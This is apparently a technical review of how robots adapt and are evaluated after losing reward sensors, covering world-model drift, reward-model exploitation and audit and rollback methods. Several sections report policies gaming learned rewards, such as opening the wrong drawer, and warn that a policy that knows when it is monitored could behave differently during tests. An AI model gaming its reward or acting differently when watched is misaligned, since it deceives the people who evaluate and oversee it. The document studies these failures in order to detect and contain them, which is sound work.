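SMAC trains a robot to handle many tasks, using logged transitions with true rewards from each task. An encoder turns a batch of these transitions into a short list of numbers, z, which identifies the task. A reward decoder predicts the reward r̂(s, a, z) for any state s and action a under that task. The policy also receives z, so the same network can open a drawer or push a button.

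After training on the log, the robot practises without rewards. For each new trajectory, the program picks a task from the log, encodes its stored transitions as z, and uses the decoder to label the new steps with rewards. It then trains the policy and its Q estimates on the old and new data together. The encoder and decoder stay fixed because there are no new true rewards to train them on.

This practice addresses a weakness in the policy after offline training, which did well when z came from logged data but worse when z came from the robot's own exploration. Pong and colleagues hypothesised that reward predictions carry over to new states more easily than policies do. If so, the old reward model could label new experience that the policy couldn't yet handle, and the policy could learn from it.

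In six simulated domains, the robot's return on new tasks rose during this practice and ended close to that of a method that received true rewards throughout. In the hardest domain, a robot arm pushed buttons, opened drawers and moved objects. The log covered 50 training tasks, and the robot had succeeded at the rewarded task in only 46% of the stored attempts.

The reward decoder's accuracy is much weaker support for the hypothesis. In the arm domain, every reward was −1 or 0. The decoder's loss was only slightly higher on test tasks (about 0.25) than on training tasks (about 0.2). But if these are mean squared errors, as the decoder's training objective suggests, always predicting −0.5 would also give a loss of 0.25. In that case, the decoder was no better than a constant guess on test tasks and only a little better on training tasks. It may still have ranked states usefully, as Wu and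 colleagues' poorly calibrated progress model did.

The comparison with the policy is also uneven. The policy did worse when z was computed from unfamiliar exploration data instead of the log. The decoder was tested on new states and actions, but only with z computed from the log.

An additional experiment, in which the robot practised without rewards in the scenes of the test tasks, gives better evidence. Its return on those tasks rose to a level comparable with practice using true rewards, but practice in the training scenes brought no improvement. The labels were therefore good enough for the robot to benefit from new situations, despite the decoder's high loss.

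SMAC doesn't fully solve sensor loss, because the robot still needs a few attempts with true rewards to adapt to a new task. The encoder uses those rewards to identify the task.

Pong and colleagues also considered why performance didn't decline as predicted rewards came to outnumber true ones. They suggest that a robot learning to adapt to any task has no wrong training data, since a label that is wrong for one task may be right for another. They add that performance could still decline if the reward model fits the log poorly. A robot with a single task lacks this protection, because each wrong label makes it learn that task incorrectly.

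### Updating a world model after a failure

Orsula and colleagues studied robots that each have one task and whose hardware fails. Their method uses DreamerV3, an existing design for a world model. The parts that matter here are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{prediction:}\quad & \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
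\text{reward head:}\quad & \hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The memory h, or recurrent state, summarises what has happened so far. When the robot receives an observation x, the encoder combines it with h to produce z, a compact code for the current state. (In SMAC, z identified a task instead.) The model can also predict z from h alone, so it can simulate the future without further observations. The policy trains on these simulated sequences, using the reward head's output as the reward for each step.

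Before deployment, the agent trained for 20 million steps across 512 copies of the simulation. The researchers varied gravity, friction, inertia and outside disturbances so that the model would cover many conditions.

After a failure, training updates only the memory function f and the prediction p. The encoder and the reward head stay frozen, along with the parts that reconstruct observations and predict whether an episode continues. The loss is

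$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction was from the code that the encoder produced after the observation arrived. Suppose the code has only two values, "straight" and "pulling right". The old dynamics give each a probability of 50%, but after seeing the rover with its jammed wheel, the encoder gives "pulling right" 90%. The loss is

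$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The loss falls to zero when the prediction is also 90%. Calculating it doesn't require a reward, so the robot can keep reducing the loss after its reward sensor is gone.

Meanwhile, the policy trains in the updated model, which now includes the pull to the right, and learns to steer against it. The researchers cut the world model's learning rate to a tenth to limit forgetting. They also added a little noise to the robot's actions so that it would encounter new transitions.

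### An hour with a broken wheel, thruster or tool

Each adaptation run used one simulated robot, since a damaged robot on another planet couldn't collect data from hundreds of copies of itself. Each run lasted 60 minutes of interaction, so the number of steps depended on how often the robot acted.

| Task | Failure | Steps in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A rover crosses an obstacle course at a target velocity | Steering and drive of the front-right wheel locked | 90,000 |
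| A spacecraft follows a moving target position and orientation | 3 of 12 thrusters dead | 36,000 |
| An arm with an electric screwdriver drives a bolt into a nut | Screwdriver mount bent by 15° | 180,000 |

The researchers compared four agents. The first used its old policy without adapting. The second learned the task from scratch on the damaged robot, to estimate the best achievable result. The third adapted its existing model and policy with true rewards from the simulator, and the fourth adapted without them. The researchers repeated each adaptation three times from the same pretrained model.

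The agent that didn't adapt failed badly at all three tasks. With true rewards, the adapting agent recovered quickly and came close to the one trained from scratch. The agent without rewards also recovered quickly at first. This is encouraging because the reward head had never received a reward from the damaged robot. But its performance stayed below that of the agent with true rewards on every task, and after the early gain it fluctuated and declined, most clearly for the spacecraft and the screwdriver.

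The robot recovered and then lost part of what it had regained, all within an hour without rewards. A mission lasting months would need either a more stable method or a reliable rule for when to stop updating.

### How an unchanged situation gets a different score

Orsula and colleagues think the decline probably comes from representation drift, in which the world model's internal values gradually stop representing what they did during pretraining. The reward head is frozen, but it takes h as an input, and the updated memory function now computes h differently. The frozen encoder has the same problem because it also receives h.

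A simplified rover shows how this can happen. Let the observation x be 1 when the rover moves at its target velocity and 0 when it is stuck. Suppose the frozen encoder and reward head are

$$z = 0.5h + 0.5x, \qquad \hat{r} = 0.5h + 0.5z$$

Before the update, the memory function gives h = 1 for the moving rover and h = 0 for the stuck one. After the update, it gives h = 0.4 for the moving rover and h = 1.2 for the stuck one.

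| Situation | x | h | z | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, before the update | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Stuck, before the update | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Moving, after the update | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Stuck, after the update | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

The rover's physical situation, its observation and all the frozen weights have not changed. But the moving rover's score has dropped from 1 to 0.55, and the stuck rover now scores higher than the moving one. A policy trained on these predictions would learn to stay stuck.

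The dynamics loss doesn't prevent this. If we treat the codes as exact values, the loss is zero when the predicted code equals the encoder's. Before the update, the rule ẑ = h predicts both codes perfectly. After the update, the rule ẑ = 0.75 − 0.125h does too, giving 0.7 for the moving rover and 0.6 for the stuck one. The loss measures only whether the predicted and encoded codes agree, and they can agree just as well with a different h.

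During pretraining, the true rewards kept this from becoming a problem. If a change in h made the reward predictions worse, the reward loss rose, and training adjusted the memory function, the reward head or both. Once the sensor is gone, there are no true rewards to drive that correction.

Some drift is harmless. If all scores fell by 0.3 and every episode had the same length, the best policy would stay the same. Drift does damage by changing the differences in score between situations, as in the table.

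### Other possible reasons for the decline

The paper suggests drift as a likely explanation but doesn't report measuring it. The simulator had the true reward at every step, so the researchers could test the idea by plotting the reward head's error over the hour. They could also rescore a fixed set of logged sequences after each update. If drift is the cause, those scores should change as performance falls.

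The agent with true rewards succeeded, which suggests that updating the dynamics isn't harmful by itself. But the paper doesn't state whether that agent's reward head was also retrained on the true rewards. If it was, the head could have adjusted to the changes in h, which would fit the drift account. If only the policy was trained on the true rewards, the comparison shows that the predicted rewards were worse but doesn't explain why.

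The policy may also have exploited errors in the frozen reward head, for the reasons given in "Why do policies exploit a reward model that is no longer corrected?" It reportedly received 2,048 updates per environment step during adaptation, compared with 32 before. That gave it many more opportunities to find errors, whether drift had caused them or they had been there from the start.

The bent screwdriver may also cause a problem separate from drift. If the screwdriver were 20 centimetres long, a 15° bend would move its tip about 5 centimetres to the side. The arm's joint readings for a correctly placed tip would then differ from those in pretraining. A reward head that had learned to recognise good alignment from joint readings would reward the old arm position, where the tip now misses the bolt. A reward based only on how far the bolt has turned would avoid this. In general, a failure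 can change how the robot moves without making the learned reward wrong, as long as the same observations still go with the same rewards.

The tests also left the robots some information that would be hard to get in the field, so the experiment tested losing the reward value but not the equipment used to measure it. The rover and spacecraft kept receiving the state of their target relative to themselves, and the arm kept receiving the position and orientation of the bolt. A real spacecraft would have to estimate its target's position with a camera or another onboard sensor, and errors in that estimate would affect both the policy and the predicted reward.

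All the results come from simulation, so transfer to a real robot is also untested. Orsula and colleagues add that the method needs far more computing power than space-grade onboard computers can provide.

### Reward heads that don't depend on the memory

A robot can prevent this kind of drift by computing the reward from a code that depends only on the current observation. In the rover example, the encoder would be z = x and the reward head r̂ = z. The moving rover would then score 1 however the dynamics changed.

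Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, built a world model of this type. Their method, ReDRAW, also freezes the original dynamics and trains a small network, δ, to correct them:

$$p(\hat{z}_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{u}_t + \delta(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)$$

The frozen model outputs scores û for the possible next codes, the correction δ is added to them, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. For future work, Orsula and colleagues suggest a similar approach that uses small adapters to limit how far the dynamics can change.

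Lanier and colleagues pretrained the model on four simulated control tasks, then changed the physics, for example by adding wind or reversing the actions. For each changed task, they gave the model 40,000 recorded steps from an expert policy, without rewards. ReDRAW reached a high return and kept it through 3 million updates, which took one to three days.

The methods that fine-tuned the existing dynamics did worse. Some improved at first, but all eventually declined, which the researchers attribute to overfitting the small dataset. The versions that retrained every part of the model declined sooner, even though they also received true rewards.

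One of the declining methods retrained only the dynamics. It used the same encoder and reward head as ReDRAW, which were frozen and did not depend on memory. The score it gave an observed situation could not drift, yet its performance still fell. So a rise followed by a decline does not by itself show that drift is the cause. Orsula and colleagues' robots kept collecting new data, which should reduce overfitting but may not have prevented it.

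ReDRAW has also worked on a physical robot. The researchers pretrained it in a simulated copy of a small road circuit, then adapted it with about 17 minutes of data from the Duckiebot, a low-cost wheeled robot with a camera. A person drove the robot to collect the data, mixing good driving with safe random actions. The simulator had supplied rewards for following the lane, but the real data contained no rewards. The team used a motion tracker only to evaluate the result.

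When Lanier and colleagues reversed the robot's controls, ReDRAW was the only method they tested that completed laps. With normal controls, ReDRAW stayed closer to the centre of the lane than the unadapted version, which could drive but strayed far from the centre. A DreamerV3 agent without adaptation drove off the track every time. The researchers suspect that its memory produced a wrong estimate of the state because the sequences of observations were unlike those in simulation. If they are right, a reward head that depends on memory can receive misleading inputs even before any update.

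This design requires the current observation to contain everything relevant to the reward, so the researchers added velocity readings to the images. A pouring robot that has to remember how much liquid has already flowed couldn't meet this condition with a camera alone. The small correction network may also be unable to represent complicated changes. With 10,000 steps of data instead of 40,000, even ReDRAW could overfit, most clearly on a task of catching a ball in a cup.

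*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can sometimes update its whole dynamics predictor without a late collapse. An encoder turns each image into a code, and a reward head trained before deployment scores that code. Both stay frozen. To choose actions without a separate policy network, the robot simulates hundreds of possible action sequences, picks one with a high predicted reward, carries out its first five actions and plans again.

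They tested the method on eight changes to the dynamics in four simulated environments, including rotated actions and delayed controls. After 500 episodes without rewards, the error in predicting future codes had fallen by 83% on average. The best task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.678, compared with 0.267 for the frozen model. In a separate test, the best score was 0.729 when updates were kept from one episode to the next and 0.289 when they were reset each time.

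The method also outperformed PPO, a standard learning algorithm, when PPO received true rewards for the same 500 episodes. This is stronger evidence that PPO needs a lot of data than that true rewards add little. A closer comparison would train JEPA-TTT's own reward head on true rewards.

JEPA-TTT also made few updates. It updated once for every 64 training sequences, so the three tasks with 50-step episodes would have had only about 250 updates each. ReDRAW's 3 million updates are a far harder test of stability, although they changed only a small correction.

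Neither design makes the reward head more accurate. If it overvalued some situation before deployment, it still does, and a better dynamics model may help the robot reach that situation. Both designs also assume that images keep their meaning. Zhang and colleagues say their method isn't designed for changes in appearance or in the task. They tested only one lasting change at a time and didn't check whether the robot could still handle its original dynamics, which would matter if someone repaired the damage.

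It is also hard to know when to stop adapting. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.678 uses the highest of ten evaluations for each change, while the average over the whole run was 0.571. They needed the true task score to find the highest evaluation, so an operator without a reward sensor would have no way to pick the best version.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walking figure and recorded the reward throughout. The reward dropped at once and then recovered, but stayed slightly below its old level because the figure still tripped occasionally. An operator with such a reward curve for Orsula and colleagues' damaged robots could have stopped the updates near the early peak. The section "How can a failing reward model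 be detected and contained after deployment?" discusses whether a robot should keep learning without a measured reward.

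## How can a failing reward model be detected and contained after deployment?

Engineers who train a policy on a reward model's scores can't use the same scores to check the result. Training raises the predicted reward by design, so the score goes up whether the robot gets better at its task or better at triggering the model's errors.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rising score reveals little about whether a robot is completing its task. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. In some runs, the reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose video reward model. In others, a program returned the other drawers to their starting positions after each attempt, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. For comparison, the researchers also used the simulator's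 own measure of task completion.

| Reward used in training | Change in Robometer's score | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +0.137 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | +0.127 | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |
| True task completion | +0.062 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer's score rose by almost the same amount in the first two rows, but only the first policy learned to open the wrong drawer more often. The true success rate would not have revealed this either, because it rose in every row. On a physical arm, policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy. Their success rate was also higher, at 17.5% compared with 10.8%.

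### Confidence and agreement between models

A reward model can output a confidence as well as a score. Krack and colleagues turn the difference between two images' scores into the probability that image a has a higher true reward than image b:

$$P(r_a > r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)/\tau}}$$

They fitted τ on part of their evaluation data. On the rest, the probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a more flexible curve reduced this to 0.1 points. They wanted such a measure partly because something may block the camera's view, but they report no test with deliberately blocked views. The small errors therefore apply to the mostly clear images in their data.

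When the camera is blocked, the formula can assign a high probability to a wrong conclusion. Suppose τ is 2 and the first image of an attempt scores 0. The formula then gives a later image that scores 4 an 88% probability of showing more progress. If a cloth falls over the camera, the network still outputs a score for the dark image, and if that score happens to be 4, the formula still gives 88%.

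*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, discusses a more formal approach called conformal prediction. Engineers run the reward model on held-out attempts with known outcomes and record its errors. If about 95 in 100 errors are below 0.2, they attach a margin of 0.2 to every later score. That margin covers 95% of later attempts only if they come from the same pool as the held-out ones. Training the policy on the scores changes the pool, because it makes highly scored attempts more common.

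A program can also reduce the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds with this method and tests it on simulated control tasks too. The method can help only if the model's uncertainty is high where its reward is wrong.

Disagreement among reward models is another warning sign. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of reward models that were not used to train it. If the score from the reward model used in training rises by 0.20 and the panel's score rises by 0.05, the panel's scores support only a quarter of the gain.

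But a panel of reward models can't reveal an error that its members share. On the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. RoboReward's larger model, which a different team built, gave both outcomes 0.95, compared with 0.79 overall, so checking either model against the other would not have revealed the error. When Luo and colleagues trained policies on RoboReward's scores instead, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points.

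### Unfamiliar inputs

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, by Fabian Domberg and Georg Schildbach, describes a test for unfamiliar situations. While the robot works, its world model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards, and a program compares these predictions with what happens. If the average error for observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the program treats this as a change and starts retraining.

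Putting socks on the rear wheels of a physical model car reduced the measured reward by about 20% because the car slid in corners. The average observation error barely changed. The error for the car's rotation rate rose sharply, but averaging probably hid it. For example, if 20 readings each have an error of 0.1 and one rises to 0.5, the average rises only from 0.10 to 0.12.

Checking each reading separately would help but cause more false alarms. If errors are normally distributed, a single reading will be off by more than three standard deviations by chance about 0.3% of the time. With 20 independent readings, at least one will be about 5% of the time.

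These tests also measure how unusual a situation is, not whether the reward is right. They can flag a robot that succeeds in a new way, and they may miss one that opens the wrong drawer, because an open drawer is a familiar sight.

### Displaced cameras, blocked views and dead sensors

A fault in the reward model's inputs can make its scores wrong even if the policy hasn't changed. Engineers can catch many of these faults without measuring the reward.

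A dead sensor is usually the easiest failure to detect, because its readings stop or stay constant. A frozen camera may keep delivering its last image, which a program can detect by checking that the image changes when the arm moves through the camera's view.

A displaced camera is harder to notice because its images look normal. If a camera 60 centimetres above a table tilts by one degree, its view shifts by about a centimetre, which is enough to matter when the robot is inserting a peg. To detect this, the robot can regularly move its gripper to a fixed position, and a program can compare where the gripper appears in the image with where it appeared at calibration. The comparison has to use the original calibration because, if the camera slips slowly, a rolling average of recent readings will shift with it and may never trigger an alarm.

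An arm placing an object often blocks the camera's view of it just when the placement needs to be scored. Moving the arm aside before scoring solves this if the result persists after the arm moves. Otherwise, a program can check whether the camera can see the relevant object at all.

When an input check fails, the program should mark the reward as missing instead of recording a prediction or a zero. The robot can keep running its existing policy if that policy doesn't depend on the faulty sensor.

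### Falls, motor current and joint positions

Some onboard sensors can reveal a failure without the reward model. An inertial sensor can detect that a walking robot has fallen, and a high motor current can indicate a jammed joint. These checks are independent of the reward model only if it doesn't use the same readings.

*AutoEval* (2025), a system for testing robot policies with little supervision, combines a learned success classifier with programmed checks that prevent damage to the robot and call a person when necessary.

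But the absence of a fault isn't evidence of success. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied simulated attempts that a robot had recorded as successes, although many had failed. One detector used only the arm's joint speeds, and another used the object's position and size in the final camera image.

| Task | False successes caught from joint speeds | False successes caught from the image |
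|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube between arms | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

In the peg task, 31.8% of the recorded successes were false. The joint-speed detector wrongly rejected about 19% of the real successes. At these rates, about 17% of the attempts it accepted would still be false successes.

Both detectors would probably do worse on a real robot. The simulation had no sensor noise, and some of the differences in joint speed were only about one part in a thousand, so Bedi treats the joint-speed results as upper limits. The detectors also learned from correctly labelled failures, which engineers would have to collect before they lost the reward sensor.

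A simple onboard check can work well, but only for failures that engineers anticipate. If they know where the cabinet is, they can use the arm's joint angles to tell whether the gripper pulled the upper or the middle drawer. That check would catch most of the wrong-drawer failures that both video models scored highly.

### Auditing sixty episodes

Human spot checks can estimate how often the model is wrong. Suppose a person checks 60 episodes, chosen at random from those the model scored as successes, and finds no false successes. If the false-success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate for which that probability is still at least 5% is

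$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

The false-success rate is therefore below about 5% with 95% confidence. One false success in the sample would raise that limit to about 7.7%. To bring the limit below 1%, the person would have to check 299 episodes without finding a false success.

This result applies only to that policy under the conditions sampled. Sixty episodes from one afternoon may all have the same lighting and objects, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the month. The person must also be able to see the true outcome. If the checks catch only half of the false successes, the limit doubles to about 9.7%.

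The audit doesn't cover real successes that the model scored as failures, so engineers need a separate sample for those. Singh and colleagues' method of asking about the highest-scoring images may find an exploited error sooner, but it can't estimate the overall error rate because those images aren't a random sample.

A random sample of all episodes can also correct the model's average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a small number of real trials to correct the bias of many simulated ones, which saved 20–25% of the real trials needed for similar precision. The same idea works with a reward model in place of the simulator. If the model scores N episodes and a person checks n of them, the corrected average is

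$$\bar{r}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{r}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j - \hat{r}_j)$$

Suppose the model's average over 1,000 episodes is 0.80, and the person's scores for 60 of them average 0.10 lower than the model's. The corrected average is 0.70. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin of error is about 0.10, so 60 checks can reveal only a large bias.

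The person also has to set the number of checks in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the result looks good will underestimate the error rate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a sequential procedure for comparing policies, which lets evaluators analyse results as they arrive and use more detailed scores than success or failure.

### Bringing back the reward sensor

Engineers can also bring back the reward sensor temporarily, for example by putting a scale under a pouring robot's cup for a day. Its readings let them test and retrain the reward model, and find errors that a person can't see, such as a pour that is 15 grams short.

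When engineers bring back a reward sensor for periodic checks, its readings cover only the days and places where it is present. If they bring it back every 30 days and a fault is equally likely to start at any time, the fault will go unnoticed for an average of 15 days. They also have to check the sensor's calibration before they use it to correct the reward model.

The policy shouldn't receive any input showing whether the sensor is present, or it could learn to behave differently during tests. In Mohammedalamen and Bowling's watering experiment, for instance, one robot learned to ask for monitoring whenever it watered a plant.

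### Why a policy update needs a new audit

An audit can find no errors and still miss one that the policy later learns to exploit. Suppose the arm takes an unusual pose in 1% of the episodes that the reward model scores as successes, and every episode with that pose is actually a failure. A random sample of 60 scored successes would miss the pose 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). If further training makes the pose more common, the audit's 5% upper limit on the error rate no longer applies.

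*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where the danger of a false success depends on whether the policy can find what triggers it. When the word "python" triggered a false success, training reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy didn't exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

Luo and colleagues offer a way to predict which failures an update will make more common. They consider training that raises the predicted reward while keeping the policy close to its starting version. At first, the share p(c) of attempts with outcome c changes according to

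$$\frac{d\ln p(c)}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{r}\mid c] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{r}]$$

where λ is the strength of training and the averages come from the starting policy's attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. In the drawer task, the difference was 0.32 for successes (0.64 − 0.32) and 0.29 for wrong-drawer failures (0.61 − 0.32), so the formula predicts that both will increase.

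To use this check, a person labels about 120 to 500 attempts by the current policy and compares the reward model's scores across outcomes. A full training run, by comparison, took 5,040 attempts. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' main studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. But it can't warn about failures that nobody has defined or that the current policy never produces.

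Small changes to the scene can matter as much as changes to the policy. In another simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. In one arrangement, training on Robometer's scores raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the same kind of training reduced the rate from 18% to zero. The starting policy chose cubes by position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from one position. Engineers therefore need a new audit after a major change to the workplace as well as after a policy update.

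### Should a deployed robot keep learning?

Freezing the policy keeps it from exploiting the reward model any further. The robot can still get worse as its motors wear or its surroundings change, so it needs continued audits. Engineers can retrain the policy when the reward sensor returns or when people have labelled enough new attempts.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed robot or other system should keep learning, rather than be frozen, when it still receives a reward that evaluates its behaviour. They give four reasons: the system's own actions change its surroundings, equipment and conditions change independently, goals change, and situations arise that training didn't cover. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning continued to work.

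Their real-world examples come from software. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, uses their responses to update its policy several times a day. One such update led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft used completed rides to keep improving how it matched drivers with passengers. Both companies could still measure whether people accepted a suggestion or completed a ride.

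Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be unobservable after deployment and that a worn sensor can give misleading readings. They compare a robot vacuum cleaner in a well-instrumented factory with the same robot in a home, where feedback is sporadic. They argue for continual learning only in systems that have a trustworthy reward. Without one, they write, "there is nothing to learn from". That is a little too strong, since a robot can still update its world model without rewards.

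Behdin and colleagues also reject the argument that fixed policies are necessarily safer, because these can also deteriorate dangerously. That is a good reason to keep checking a frozen policy, but not to train on predicted rewards that nobody can correct. They recommend continuous validation and a fallback policy.

Robots can learn continually if people or instruments keep reporting the outcomes of their attempts. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots shared their attempts at packaging phones, and their success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The method finds successful attempts that resemble situations where the robots failed and trains the policy on the recorded actions. It doesn't require new demonstrations, but the successful attempts must be labeled. If a reward model supplied those labels without correction, the whole fleet could learn from the same failed attempt wrongly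 labeled a success.

Engineers can let the robot adapt briefly to a particular fault, then freeze its policy again. This suits faults that leave the task unchanged, such as a weaker motor, but it needs a rule for when to stop adapting and when to restore the old policy.

### When is adaptation complete?

Domberg and Schildbach end adaptation once the reward, the prediction errors and three internal training signals have all stabilised. A simulated four-legged robot with slower motors in one leg regained stable walking after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. In one failed run, the signals never stabilised, and the program eventually stopped the adaptation.

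Their program needed no human supervision, but it did have a measured reward. Only some of its criteria would still work after sensor loss.

| Signal | What it depends on | Use after sensor loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Measured reward | None |
| Error in predicted reward | Measured reward | None |
| Error in predicted observations | Onboard sensors | Detects some changes in movement |
| Dynamics loss | Onboard sensors | Shows whether the world model's predictions have settled |
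| Size of the advantage | Predicted reward | Shows whether the policy is still finding higher predicted rewards |
| Value loss | Predicted reward | Shows whether estimated returns match the model's own rewards |

The last four signals could reveal an adaptation that never settles, but they could look normal if the policy has settled on a behavior that the reward model mistakes for success. Once a robot always uses an arm pose that the model wrongly scores as perfect, it has no higher reward to find, and its return estimates are accurate relative to the model's predicted rewards. The dynamics loss can also fall while the meaning of the predicted reward drifts.

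Putting socks on the model car hardly changed the average observation error, so a program without measured rewards might never have started adapting. When the car had earlier moved from simulation to the real track, its driving stabilised after about 10,000 steps, but its reward took about 40,000 steps to return to the level it had reached in simulation. The researchers needed the measured reward to know that the car had recovered that performance.

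They also recommend simple, task-specific criteria, such as whether a robot can keep its balance. Engineers can still use these after sensor loss if the robot measures them onboard. A factory inspection robot might adapt only until it can reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet may have to accept more risk because nobody can rescue it.

### Setting a rollback rule

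Before adaptation starts, engineers can test similar faults in simulation, where the true reward is available, and use the results to set a maximum number of updates. A limit is useful because performance can decline after an early recovery, as it did with Orsula and colleagues' robots. A robot that reaches the limit should stop learning even if its predicted reward is still rising.

A signal independent of the reward model, such as a count of falls, can trigger an earlier stop. Suppose a walking robot normally falls in 2% of its walks, and the rule is to restore the old policy if it falls three times in the first 20 walks. If the fall rate hasn't changed, the rule would trigger less than 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, it would trigger about 96% of the time. But if the rate has risen only to 5%, it would trigger just 8% of the time, so a robot that passes this test still needs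 an audit.

If the robot adapted because of a fault, restoring the old policy may bring back the poor performance the fault caused. The rule should therefore specify a safe alternative, such as stopping or moving slowly to a place where someone can repair the robot.

Restoring only the policy may not be enough. If the reward model takes a world model's memory as input, engineers have to restore the memory function, encoder and reward head together, because they depend on one another. *Physical AI* (2026) applies the same principle to a fleet of vial-opening robots, treating the model weights, image processing, controller settings and firmware as a single configuration and linking each robot to its own camera and force-sensor calibration.

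In that example, a few robots first test a new policy under supervision while others keep using the old one for comparison. Engineers have to compare results separately for each gripper type, because a better fleet average can hide a decline on one type. If the caps start slipping more often, the engineers restore the previous configuration, check the calibration and run a physical test before putting the robots back to work. These steps can't recover a spilled sample, so the first trials should use expendable samples.
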